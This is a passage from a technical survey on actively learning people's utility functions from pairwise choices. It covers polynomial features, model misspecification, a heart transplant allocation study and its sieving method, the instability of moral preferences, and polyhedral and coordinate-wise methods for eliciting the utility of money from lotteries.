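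Nonlinear features often violate the second condition. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the absolute difference in x₁x₂ between two options is never larger than the absolute differences in x₁ and x₂ added together. Directions dominated by the product therefore never occur, and a composing learner can't produce them either, so the theorem about composed queries doesn't strictly apply. The leave and bonus example shows that the weights can still be easy to find, and Sharma notes that many distributions with missing directions are easy. But for polynomial features, someone has to check this case by case.

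Black and colleagues and Wang and Dughmi both repeat the objection that invented options may make no sense to people. For the ideal-point model, *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) computes the best imaginary pair and then looks for usable pairs in the pool. The imaginary pair has its midpoint at the current estimate of the ideal point, and its two options lie on either side along the most uncertain direction. Replacing each imaginary option with the nearest real item can give a pair that points in a quite different direction, so for pools with few dimensions the method measures closeness by how much information a substitute would lose.

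Nadagouda and colleagues also assume that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. The noise in their model grows with an option's distance from the ideal point, so their method tends to choose pairs a moderate distance apart. The theorems above don't account for this, and in them a pair with the right direction is equally useful however far apart its options are.

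### The number of polynomial features

Polynomials are a natural choice when the shape of the utility is unknown, because with a high enough degree they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. With d attributes, there are C(d + k, k) − 1 products of degree at most k, excluding the constant, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table applies the bisection formula to these counts, with an error of 0.01 and no noise.

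| Attributes | Degree | Features | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 148 |
| 5 | 3 | 55 | 460 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 65 |
| 10 | 2 | 65 | 553 |
| 10 | 3 | 285 | 2,760 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 148 |
| 20 | 2 | 230 | 2,190 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,770 | 19,527 |

For a fixed degree k, the number of features grows like d^k, much more slowly than the exponential growth for arbitrary monotone utilities. Learning the utility still takes more questions than most people will answer. At ten seconds a question, learning a utility over ten attributes with squares and pairwise products takes an hour and a half, and adding cubic terms raises that to nearly eight hours.

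The table makes the larger models look better than they are. It assumes that the learner can produce every direction, which it can't for polynomials. An error of 0.01 is also a looser target when there are many weights. With 1,770 features the average weight is about 0.0006, so an estimate can meet the target and still be badly wrong about most of the weights.

The formula also assumes non-negative weights, so the learner has to know in advance whether each feature raises or lowers the utility. Diminishing returns imply a negative weight on x², so −x² can serve as the feature instead. The sign is harder to know for a product of two attributes, which may be complements for one person and substitutes for another.

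For these reasons, a few well-chosen features are preferable to a complete polynomial. A logarithm or a square root can describe diminishing returns with one weight. If only one pair of attributes seems likely to interact, the model can include the product of that pair and omit the others.

### When a feature is missing

The guarantees above assume that some weight vector explains the person's preferences exactly. Suppose the learner in the leave and bonus example omits the product and assumes u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If it asks only about options with no basic bonus, it finds the tie at €500 and concludes the weights are 0.625 and 0.375. If it adds €1,000 to both options, it finds the tie at €700 and concludes they are 0.7 and 0.3. In both cases the search runs normally and, after seven answers, appears to locate each weight to within 0.002.

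The first of these learners will make mistakes. When a person can choose either nine days of leave plus €1,000 or a bonus of €1,600, it predicts a utility of 0.56 for the leave package and 0.60 for the larger bonus, and so predicts that the person takes the bonus. The person's true utilities are 0.51 for the leave package and 0.48 for the bonus, so they take the leave package. The stated precision of 0.002 did not reflect the actual error.

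If the part of the utility missing from the model changes the utility difference between two options by at most η, it can only reverse answers to pairs whose modelled utilities differ by less than η. Bisection quickly comes to select those pairs, so asking more questions of the same kind can't reduce its error below a level that depends on η.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated mismatches between how a person chooses and what the learner assumes, for choices like which patient should receive a kidney. In some simulations, the person followed a small decision tree while the learner assumed a linear utility. In others, the person used interactions between features that the learner omitted, or the person and the learner used different features. At best, active learning found the closest utility in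 the assumed class, which could still predict the person's choices poorly. When the mismatch was large, active learning did no better than asking random questions.

Jamieson and Nowak's trial on real data suggests that such mismatches can be substantial. They used people's judgments of how similar 100 audio signals sounded to place the signals on a two-dimensional map. Although the map drew on all the data, rankings read off it disagreed with the human judgments on 23% of pairs. The active algorithm asked about 14.5% of the pairs and disagreed on 31%. Adding a third dimension lowered these errors to 21% and 29%. Most of the algorithm's error therefore didn't come from asking fewer questions, but the trial can't separate human inconsistency from missing dimensions.

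With error-free answers, a missing feature is easy to detect if the learner checks for it. The ties at €500 and €700 are incompatible under the two-feature model, so a learner that combines both sets of answers has an empty version space. Even one check question at a different bonus level, such as the choice between the leave and €1,600, would have exposed the problem. Detection is harder with noisy answers, because a contradiction may come from a mistaken answer rather than a missing feature.

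In *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), the person improves on options that the learner proposes, and each improvement counts as a preference for the new option over the old. As soon as no weights on the current features can represent the person's utility, the learner asks for a critique, meaning a property that its proposal gets wrong. It adds this property to φ as a new feature with an initial weight of zero. Going from ten features to eleven raises the noise-free bisection count only from 65 questions to 73.

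## A heart transplant study with 26 participants

Simulations can show how much harm a wrong assumption does, but not how often people's preferences violate it. Zilberstein and colleagues tested a linear utility on people in a study of how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Most earlier studies of organ allocation ask which of two patients should receive an organ. This study instead had participants compare results for the whole transplant system, because a choice between patients mixes a person's goals for the system with their opinion about how to reach them.

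Six attributes describe each result: the life years gained per donor heart, one-year survival among patients still waiting, the share of patients who receive a heart within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance a heart travels. In one question, option B gives 10.4 life years per heart against 9.7 for option A, and 67.4% survival on the waiting list against 53.5%. But only 57.2% of patients from poor areas get a transplant under B, against 62.6% under A. The other three attributes differ less. The participant chooses A, B or "too close to call".

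### Cuts through the analytic centre

The method starts with up to 30 questions that cut the version space. Each cut leaves a slack of 0.01 in utility so that a slightly wrong answer does not remove the true weights.

Every cut passes through the analytic centre of the version space. Each weight vector is some distance from contradicting each answer and from making each weight negative, and the analytic centre is the vector for which the product of these distances is largest. The product is zero on the boundary, so the centre lies well inside. Before the first question, the centre is the vector of equal weights. In the flats example, after two answers have placed w between 0.25 and 0.5, the centre is 0.383, close to the midpoint of 0.375.

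The learner also chooses the direction of the cut, taking the one in which the product falls most slowly around the centre because the version space is usually longest in that direction. It then constructs two profiles that differ along this direction, lie 0.3 apart and have equal utility under the central weights. Like older polyhedral methods, the learner picks a new direction for every question, whereas bisection fixes its axes in advance.

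The learner can stop once the version space is small enough, and its size then bounds the error. But nobody can say beforehand how many cuts that will take, and Zilberstein and colleagues note that the cuts can stall when the target precision is high. They therefore add a sieving phase, which has a bound on the expected number of questions.

### Sieving the remaining candidates

All the profiles lie on the positive part of the unit sphere, as in the earlier lower bound for monotone utilities. The profile with the highest utility points in the same direction as the person's weights, so finding their favourite profile is the same as finding their weights. The learner covers the sphere with a fine grid of candidate profiles and looks for the best one. At the study's target error of 0.05, the grid contains several million profiles.

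In each round, the method draws a random sample of candidates, adds the best profile found so far, and sorts them by asking the person to compare pairs. It then discards every candidate, sampled or not, that cannot be better than the top-ranked one. When few candidates are left, it compares them one by one.

A sorted list can rule out profiles that the person has never seen. Suppose someone ranks three policies in this order:

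| Policy | Life years per heart | Waiting-list survival | Transplant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 85% | 60% |
| B | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| C | 9 | 86% | 63% |

Since A beats B, one life year is worth at least two points of survival. Since B beats C, a point of survival is worth at least three points of the transplant rate. A life year is therefore worth at least six points of the transplant rate, so a policy with 9 life years, 85% survival and a 66% transplant rate cannot be better than A.

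Cohen-Addad and colleagues, who developed the sieving method, define the envelope of a sorted list to cover all such conclusions. If x₁, …, x_k are the profiles from best to worst, the envelope contains every sum α₁(x₁ − x₂) + … + α_{k−1}(x_{k−1} − x_k) with no negative α. If x₁ − x is in the envelope, x has no more utility than x₁. In the example, A minus the new policy is (1, 0, −6), which equals (A − B) + 2(B − C). A linear program checks each candidate, and millions of checks take seconds. The learner also discards candidates that cannot beat the current best under any weights that remain after the cuts.

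### Conic dimension and the bound on questions

The sample must be large enough for many comparisons to follow from its order. The conic dimension k measures the required size. It is the length of the longest list of profiles in which the order of the earlier profiles never determines how the next one compares with the first.

If the learner draws about 2k of N candidates, it can discard at least half of all candidates on average. We can show this by going through the candidates from best to worst and shortlisting each sampled one whose comparison with the top profile does not follow from the shortlist so far. The shortlist can never have more than k members. Each candidate whose comparison does not follow has a 2k/N chance of being in the sample, and if it is, the shortlist grows by one. If there were more than N/2 such candidates on average, the shortlist would average more than k members,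 which is impossible.

Conic dimension is a slightly weaker variant of the inference dimension in *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017). Their learner separates the items a person likes from those they don't, and can ask both "do you like this?" and "which do you like more?". The inference dimension is the smallest k such that, among any k items, at least one item's label follows from answers about the others. It is 3 for a threshold on a line. If three items have the same label, the middle item's label follows from the outer two. Otherwise, the middle item has the same label as one of the outer items, and that outer item's label follows from the other two. With inference dimension k, the learner can label n items using on the order of k log k log n questions.

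The inference dimension is 5 for linear classifiers in the plane. In three or more dimensions it is infinite, and Kane and colleagues construct n points for which a learner needs on the order of n answers even if it can ask both kinds of question. The inference dimension is finite if the items' coordinates have limited precision or the items lie some minimum distance from the boundary. The transplant method avoids the same difficulty by tolerating a small error. It counts a profile as new only if the profile lies some minimum distance outside the envelope.

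With this tolerance, k is of order d log(1/ε), and sorting takes of order k log k questions. The grid has of order (1/ε)^d candidates, so repeated halving takes of order d log(1/ε) rounds. Multiplying the questions by the rounds gives Zilberstein and colleagues' bound on the expected number of questions, which is of order d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), plus the constant number of cuts. This is roughly the square of the packing minimum.

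The bound's constants are too large for it to be of much practical use here. With six attributes and an error of 0.05, the formula behind it gives a k of 118, so each round would sort 236 profiles and take more than 1,500 questions. The study's settings imply samples of about 18. Discards are just as safe with smaller samples, but the proof that half the candidates disappear no longer applies. Sorting 18 unrelated profiles takes at least 53 comparisons, while participants answered about 40 questions on average, including the cuts. For most participants, then, it must have been almost entirely the cuts that narrowed down the candidates.

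The sieve can also use features other than the original attributes. If u(x) = w·φ(x), the learner can sort real outcomes and apply the envelope test to their features, which avoids the earlier problem of finding options with prescribed features. The learner then finds the best outcome on the list, though not necessarily the weights. The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. For outcomes with twenty yes/no attributes, the bound on k rises from 168 if only the attributes matter to about 2,600 if all pairwise products matter too.

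Errors in the answers are a more serious problem for the sieve, because utility is almost flat around the favourite profile. A profile 0.05 away from the favourite is only 0.00125 worse. Zilberstein and colleagues limit the effect of errors by capping the sum of the α coefficients at 4. If each answer can be off by 0.01 in utility, the sieve may then discard a profile that is better than the current best by about 0.04, which corresponds to an error of up to 0.28 in the weights. The guarantee of 0.05 holds only for error-free answers.

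### Simulations

Before recruiting participants, Zilberstein and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people with six attributes. For each target error they used the same 20 random weight vectors and allowed at most 250 questions. Asking random questions did not reach the targets within this limit. Sieving alone needed over 100 questions at the stricter targets, and cuts alone needed up to about 50. Combining sieving and cuts took fewer questions than either alone, and about as many as the bisection method of Ge and colleagues.

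The combined method also needed fewer questions than minimax regret, an older method for finding a recommendation whose worst possible loss is small under all weights still in the version space. Minimax regret normally picks one option from a fixed list, and a small loss on one list does not guarantee a small loss on another. To make the comparison fair, the simulation measured regret over the whole sphere. Over the sphere, the worst loss is half the squared error in the weights, so a small enough loss determines the weights.

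In a second set of simulations, the learner saw utilities with a random error of up to δ. The combined method's error in the weights was 30% lower than that of bisection. This is probably because a wrong answer can make bisection discard the half that contains the true weight, and further questions along that axis cannot recover it. The combined method's error still reached about 0.35 when δ was 0.1, an angle of 20 degrees between the true and estimated weights. These simulated people never made a mistake when the utilities differed by more than δ, which is easier for the learner than the Bradley-Terry model, where mistakes are possible on any pair.

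### What the participants answered

The 26 people who completed the study answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The bisection formula gives 30 questions at the same precision if nobody makes mistakes. Another 22 people quit after 8.3 questions on average, and Zilberstein and colleagues excluded them. The results cover only slightly more than half of those who started, and people who found the trade-offs hard to judge may well have been more likely to quit. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had a doctorate.

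On average, life years gained received a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and distance 0.04. In a simulation with 2019 patient data, a policy optimised for the average weights achieved 0.95 of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 0.66 for the current US policy and 0.92 for a policy that maximises life years. All three policies were scored with the learned utility, so the results cannot show whether a linear utility was the right choice.

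The better test is how well each person's weights predicted their answers to ten further random questions. The predictions matched 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% after removing the 12 "too close to call" answers. With only 26 participants, the 80.0% figure is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction.

Agreement rises to 93.6% if wrong predictions also count as correct when the model's utilities for the two profiles differ by no more than 0.1. About two thirds of the wrong predictions were on pairs this close. But 0.1 is a generous margin, because with the average weights, utility on the sphere only ranges from 0.04 to 0.50. If the random profiles were spread evenly over the sphere and the weights were as unequal as the participants', roughly half of the pairs would fall within the margin. Random answers would then agree with the model about three quarters of the time.

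### Would a nonlinear model have done better?

Zilberstein and colleagues tested this with language models, which can apply any rule they infer. Thirteen of the 26 participants had explained at least one of their choices in writing. Three language models predicted each person's ten test answers from that person's earlier answers and explanations. The prompts encouraged the models to look for patterns such as thresholds.

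| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6–73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the linear prediction | 72.3–79.2% |
| Linear utility, with the language model deciding close pairs | 74.6–77.7% |

The best language model was right on 103 of 130 questions and the linear utility on 107. A difference of four answers from 13 people is weak evidence that the linear utility is better. There is stronger evidence that these language models did not capture a nonlinear pattern absent from the weights, since using them to predict the close pairs reduced the number of correct predictions by between 6 and 10.

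This doesn't show that the participants' preferences were linear. The study did not fit a nonlinear utility, such as one with logarithms or a few products, to the same answers, and a language model guessing a rule from about 40 answers is not a substitute for one. The earlier answers also favoured the linear model, because the learner chose the questions to estimate linear weights. Most of the questions compared nearby profiles around the current estimate, and a smooth curve looks almost straight over a short distance, so the language models had little evidence of curvature.

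Restricting profiles to the sphere also hides one kind of diminishing returns. The squares of the six scaled attributes always sum to 1 on the sphere, so subtracting the same multiple of every square from a linear utility lowers the utility of all profiles equally. Someone with this kind of diminishing returns in all six attributes would answer every question on the sphere exactly as a linear model predicts. Actual policies can produce results off the sphere, where the two utilities can give different rankings.

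Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) compared linear and nonlinear models more directly in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They fitted a separate model to each person in two groups, of 15 and 40 people, who had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their own two-stage model first passes each attribute through a learned curve, which never switches between rising and falling and may depend on one other attribute. The model then adds up the results. They also simulated five decision-makers with known nonlinear rules.

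| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Sum of smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For the real participants, the linear model was practically as accurate as the best nonlinear one and better than several others. A more flexible model can describe more kinds of preferences, but it has more to estimate from the same answers.

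The simulated column shows that the difference in accuracy between the two models is weak evidence about the shape of a utility. One simulated person gave a point for having any dependents, a point for waiting more than six years and a point to the patient who would gain more life years, then added random noise. The linear model predicted this person's choices 74% of the time and the two-stage model 76%. Across all five simulated people, the difference was only four percentage points, even though every rule was nonlinear. The transplant study had an uncertainty of about six percentage points, so it could easily have missed a difference that small.

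One real participant's choices followed a similar pattern. The curves fitted by Cousins and colleagues suggest that this person cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependents, but little about whether there was a second. Life years gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The linear model captured none of this, yet it predicted ordinary choices almost as well, with 76% accuracy against 78% for the two-stage model. But a policy designed with the linear weights would give life years the same importance for every patient, which is not what this person wants.

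People also describe using such rules. In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants rated how well strategies such as if-then cutoffs and weighted features described their kidney decisions. According to Cousins and colleagues, some interviewees only considered whether a patient had any dependents, and others counted how many features favoured each patient. Rules like these may be less common for system-wide results, since an average or a percentage has no natural equivalent of "any dependents", but the transplant study did not test this.

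### Answers that change from day to day

Some of the wrong predictions in the transplant study probably reflect inconsistent answers, which no model could predict. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating six pairs of patients over ten sessions in two weeks. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people almost always repeated their choice. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time. They did so more often when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar utilities, as random utility models predict.

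The changes also affected the estimated weights. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each session of 60 answers, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 83 to 85% of pairs on average. Limited data explain part of the disagreement, because models fitted to a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on only about 90%. The remaining gap suggests that people's decision rules shifted between sessions.

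If two models of the same person agree on about 84% of kidney choices, a model that predicts 80.0% of someone's choices in the transplant study may be close to the best possible. This comparison is rough because the two tasks differ. Estimating the best possible accuracy directly would require repeating some questions, but the ten test questions were new random pairs.

Instability is a particular problem for active learning, because early answers determine later questions. Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people with linear utilities who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. One active learner chose the pair closest to its current decision boundary, and the other, a Bayesian learner, chose the pair with the largest information gain. Both did better than random questions before the change. With five features and an early change, the Bayesian learner soon did better than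 random questions again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active learners often did no better than random questions for the rest of the 50 questions, and sometimes did worse.

The type of noise also mattered. If the simulated person had fixed weights but made random errors, the Bayesian learner did better than random questioning even when the errors were large. If the person used slightly different weights for every question, active learning gave almost no advantage. Random errors mostly change answers when the two options have similar utility, but changing weights can also reverse answers when the utilities are not close.

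Smaller mismatches between the person and the model did less harm than the large ones described earlier. When the learner left out only a few products relative to the number of features, active learning still beat random questions after 30 answers. When the person followed a decision tree, the Bayesian learner was slightly ahead with many features, but with few features both active learners did about as well as random questions or worse.

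The transplant method may be vulnerable to such changes because it never revisits a cut. If someone's priorities settle only after ten questions, their early answers may already have excluded their later weights from the version space by more than a slack of 0.01 can correct. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less influence when preferences are likely to shift, and including interactions between features by default, with a penalty that removes interactions the answers don't support. But discounting early answers wastes questions if the person was consistent, and with six attributes, adding all 15 pairwise products increases the number of weights from 6 to 21.

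## The utility of money, learned from choices between lotteries

The transplant study assumed that utility is linear in each attribute and estimated how people trade the attributes off against each other. When money is the only attribute, there are no such trade-offs, so only the shape of the utility curve has to be learned. An investment adviser needs to know this shape because it determines how much risk a client will accept for a higher average return.

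Unlike choices between sure amounts, choices between lotteries can reveal the shape of the utility function. Suppose the amounts run from €0 to €400. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, so the learner can set u(0) = 0 and u(400) = 1. It then offers a choice between €100 for certain and a lottery that pays €400 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected utility is p, so the person takes the €100 exactly when u(100) is above p. The learner can therefore find u(100) with the binary search from the flats example, using p in place of t. The search ends near 0.25 for someone with a linear utility and near 0.5 for someone whose utility is proportional to the square root of the amount.

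### From a curve to a few unknowns

A curve has infinitely many values, so the learner picks a few amounts, called breakpoints, and treats utility as linear between them. With a breakpoint every €100, four increments describe the curve. The first, v₁, is the rise in utility from €0 to €100, v₂ is the rise from €100 to €200, and so on. No increment is negative, because more money is never worse. The increments sum to 1, so three of them determine the fourth.

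The utility of €150 is then v₁ + ½v₂. The breakpoints define a feature map with φ(150) = (1, ½, 0, 0), and the increments are the weights on those features. A lottery's features are the probability-weighted average of its prizes' features, so a 40% chance of €150 has features (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0). Expected utility is therefore linear in the increments, and each choice between two lotteries cuts the space of possible increments along a hyperplane.

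With lotteries, the learner can raise one feature while lowering another, whereas the larger of two sure amounts is at least as high on every feature. For example, a 75% chance of €50 has features (0.375, 0, 0, 0), and a 25% chance of €150 has features (0.25, 0.125, 0, 0). The person prefers the first lottery if v₁ is larger than v₂, meaning that the first €100 adds more utility than the second €100.

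### The polyhedral method

Much of the work on choosing such questions builds on a polyhedral method from market research, which Toubia, Hauser and Simester published in 2004 for finding out which product features a customer values. The version space is a polyhedron, because each answer adds a flat face. The method finds its analytic centre, which the transplant study also used, and the longest axis of an ellipsoid around that centre. The two points where this axis meets the boundary represent two very different customers who both fit the answers so far. For each one, the method looks for their favourite product among those that a customer at the centre values at no more than some amount D. The real customer then compares the two products. If both are worth exactly D at the centre, the cut passes through it, and the two extreme customers answer differently.

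*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to money, with increments in place of feature weights. One end of the longest axis determines a sure amount, and the other determines a lottery with two prizes. The method tries ten values of D and chooses the question whose cut is closest to perpendicular to that axis. It does not require knowing whether the utility curve bends up or down, or where the bend changes direction.

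They simulated a person with an S-shaped utility, which is steepest around zero and flatter for large gains and losses. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the results at the breakpoints were:

| Questions | Largest error of the central estimate | Widest range still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The estimate was fairly good after 50 questions, but the answers alone could not have shown this. Even after 100 questions, they left a range of 0.29 for the utility of some amount. Plain binary search does slightly better here. Five questions about each of 19 evenly spaced amounts, 95 in all, narrow the range to about 0.23 or less for every amount, including those in between. Zhang and colleagues also propose a second kind of question that works much like a step of this binary search. It is a choice between the breakpoint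 with the widest range and a gamble between the best and worst amounts. Their later experiments alternate the two kinds.

No one has proved how fast either polyhedral method shrinks the version space. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear*, give two reasons. First, each cut depends on which products or lotteries solve the optimisation problems, so it may not be perpendicular to the longest axis, and successive cuts may be almost parallel. Second, the ellipsoid is not designed to keep the farthest candidate as close to the centre as possible, so its size does not guarantee any reduction in the largest error.

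Wei and colleagues show the first problem in a simulation with a long, thin version space. The polyhedral method's first four cuts were nearly parallel and did not narrow the range of possible utilities at the first breakpoint. After 12 questions, however, the method was about as precise as the one they propose instead.

### Perpendicular cuts through the smallest ball

The coordinate-wise method of Wei and colleagues decides on the cuts first and then builds questions that produce them. A utility with N pieces has N − 1 free increments, and each round uses N − 1 questions:

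1. Find the smallest ball that contains the version space.
2. Choose N − 1 perpendicular directions and place a cut through the centre of the ball at right angles to each.
3. For each cut, build two lotteries between which a person on the cut would be indifferent, and ask which one the real person prefers.

With two free increments, the ball is a disc. Two perpendicular cuts through its centre leave a quarter of the disc, and the smallest circle containing that quarter has 0.71 times the original radius. In general, each round multiplies the radius by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). If the starting radius is r₀, any two candidates that remain after k rounds are therefore at most 2r₀(1 − 1/(N − 1))^(k/2) apart.

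To build the lotteries, the method takes one prize from each gap between breakpoints, such as its midpoint. Only the largest prize lies in the last gap, so the cut determines how much likelier that prize must be in one lottery than in the other. The method then repeats this step for each smaller prize in descending order. Each prize goes into the lottery where it must be likelier, and the remaining probability goes to the lowest amount. Wei and colleagues prove that this works for every cut, whereas the choice between a sure amount and a two-prize lottery can't produce every cut.

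### A utility with four pieces

Wei and colleagues work through an example with breakpoints at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can stand for hundreds of euros. The true increments are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so each extra €100 is worth more to this person than the one before. At the start, the smallest ball around all possible values of (v₁, v₂, v₃) has its centre at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and a radius of 0.816. The first round consists of three questions, and every lottery pays nothing if none of its listed prizes comes up:

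| Lottery A | Lottery B | Person prefers A if, roughly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.1% chance of €50 | 24.6% chance of €150, 0.3% chance of €250 | v₁ > v₂ | B |
| 15.7% chance of €150, 34.3% chance of €250 | 16.3% chance of €50, 33.7% chance of €350 | v₁ + v₂ > 0.67 | B |
| 36.8% chance of €150, 5.2% chance of €350 | 37.0% chance of €50, 20.9% chance of €250 | v₃ < 0.33 | A |

The answers leave about 22% of the original volume. The smallest ball containing the remaining region has a radius of about 0.37, well below the guaranteed 0.67. Its centre is the new estimate and corresponds to increments of about 0, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, which are still far from the true ones.

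The questions are harder than they need to be. The second tests almost the same thing as a choice between €200 for certain and a 67% chance of €400. In the third, the two lotteries have expected utilities of 0.115 and 0.113, so a real person might well pick the wrong one.

### How fast the bound grows

For an error of at most ε = 0.01 in the increments, the formula gives 26 rounds, or 78 questions. When there are many pieces, each round shrinks the radius by a fraction of only about 1/(2(N − 1)), so the method needs about 2(N − 1) ln(2r₀/ε) rounds. Each round takes N − 1 questions, so the total is about 2(N − 1)² ln(2r₀/ε) questions.

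The counting argument, applied to the volumes of the space of increments and a ball of diameter ε, gives a much lower minimum, which grows roughly in proportion to N − 1.

Binary search comes close to it. The learner finds the utility of each breakpoint separately, by offering that amount against a gamble on the top prize. This takes about (N − 1) log₂(2√(N − 1)/ε) questions for the same precision. With ε = 0.01, the three numbers compare as follows:

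| Pieces | Counting minimum | Binary search at each breakpoint | Coordinate-wise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 27 | 78 |
| 6 | 29 | 45 | 235 |
| 11 | 54 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 21 | 98 | 200 | 4,120 |

The simpler procedure therefore has the better guarantee, and each of its questions involves at most one sure amount and one gamble. Wei and colleagues add a proved rate for a method in the polyhedral family, which chooses its directions anew in each round.

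The bound is weak because it measures progress by the radius of a ball. Ten mutually perpendicular cuts through the centre of a ten-dimensional ball leave about a thousandth of its volume, but the smallest ball around that piece has a radius only 5% smaller than the original. The proof encloses the remaining region in a new ball after every round, which loses most of the progress. The method can need far fewer questions than the bound. Wei and colleagues simulated 100 customers choosing headphones, with a linear utility over four attributes. About 10 questions were enough to find out whether each attribute raises or lowers the utility, while the corresponding bound was 39.

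Assumptions about the shape of the curve further reduce the number of questions needed. If each extra €100 adds less utility than the one before, the four increments must come in decreasing order, which is one of 24 possible orders. This lowers the minimum number of questions given by the counting argument from 19 to 14. With 11 increments, the minimum falls from 54 to 29.

One binary search is enough to fit a formula with a single parameter, such as u(x) = (x/400)^a. But suppose someone's true utilities for €100, €200 and €300 are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A search that uses only questions about €200 gives a = 1, which implies that the person is indifferent to risk. The fitted formula then predicts that they prefer a 30% chance of €400 to a sure €100, when they would take the €100.

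### Curves that bend between the breakpoints

Most utility curves are not made of straight pieces, so joining the breakpoints with straight lines adds a further error. Wei and colleagues prove that this error is at most Lh/4 if the slope of the curve never exceeds L and the widest gap between breakpoints is h. At a fraction λ of the way across a gap, the line gives (1 − λ) times the utility at the left end plus λ times the utility at the right end. The true utility is at most λLh above the left end and at most (1 − λ)Lh below the right end. The error is (1 − λ) times the first difference minus λ times the second, so its size is at most λ(1 − λ)Lh, which is largest in the middle of the gap. The result does not cover a square root that starts at €0, because its slope there is infinite.

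Even a small error of this kind can make the learner rule out the true utility function. Zhang and colleagues call this a direction error. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the true utility is u(x) = 1 − (x − 1)² for amounts between 0 and 1, and the breakpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The person chooses between 0.3 for certain and a lottery that pays 0.5 with probability 55% and 0.1 otherwise. The sure amount has utility 0.51 and the lottery has expected utility 0.498, so the person takes the sure amount.

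The learner's straight line gives the sure amount a utility of only 0.47. Because 0.3 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, a straight line makes it worth as much as an even chance of the two, and the lottery offers a better than even chance of 0.5. A straight line can fit the choice only if utility decreases as the amount rises from 0.1 to 0.5. That contradicts the assumption that more money is never worse, so the version space is empty.

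In this case the learner at least detects the problem. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with a steep exponential utility, it doesn't. The learner infers from the first answer that v₁ is at least about as large as v₂, when the true values are 0.18 and 0.81. After the second answer, the version space no longer contains the true values, but it still isn't empty.

Zhang and colleagues prevent direction errors by turning every prize into a breakpoint, so the straight-line version agrees with the true curve at every amount in the questions. The new breakpoints also tend to fall where the curve is steep, because the method picks sure amounts at evenly spaced levels of estimated utility. But a question can then add an unknown as well as a constraint. Rounding the amounts limits the number of unknowns. In their simulations, the possible range shrank fastest when they rounded to one decimal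 place, which allowed at most 11 breakpoints.

Wei and colleagues instead use only existing breakpoints as prizes. After one or more rounds of cuts, the method adds a breakpoint in the middle of the widest gap, splits that gap's increment into two unknown parts and continues. Unlike the method of Zhang and colleagues, theirs requires the learner to know L. At the start of each stage, every curve that fits the answers is within

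Lh/2 + 2√(N − 1)·r

of the true curve, where r is the radius of the smallest ball at that point. The first term contains two interpolation errors, one for the true curve and one for the candidate. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the increments. Both terms go to zero, so the method eventually finds the curve.

The guaranteed error shrinks very slowly, however. If each stage halves the radius, then by the formulas of Wei and colleagues, h and r fall like 1/k after k stages. But √(N − 1) grows like √k, so the error bound falls only like 1/√k. Stage k can take on the order of k² questions, so the first k stages together can take on the order of k³. An error of η is therefore guaranteed only after on the order of 1/η⁶ questions. Binary search on a sufficiently fine grid needs on the order of (1/η) log(1/η), and the counting minimum for one attribute is of order 1/η.

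The placement of the breakpoints also matters in simulations. Wei and colleagues tested a curve that completes 95% of its rise in the first eighth of the range. In one run, the largest error still possible fell only from 0.39 to 0.38 between questions 15 and 62, because the widest gaps were in the flat part of the curve. After 100 questions it was 0.20. A learner that already knows roughly where the curve is steep can avoid much of this waste by placing more of the first breakpoints there.

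### Mistakes and distorted probabilities

The guarantees assume that people never answer wrongly, because a single mistake can permanently remove the true curve. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may make more mistakes when lotteries have many prizes. With 11 pieces, one question can involve up to 11 prizes besides the lowest amount, each with its own probability. The trials described so far all used simulated people, who can compare such lotteries without effort.

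The methods also assume that people maximise expected utility. In other theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, people can treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Suppose someone values money in proportion to the amount but treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%. They are indifferent between a coin flip for €400 and a sure €160. The learner therefore estimates u(160) as 0.5 and produces a curved utility function, although the true one is straight.

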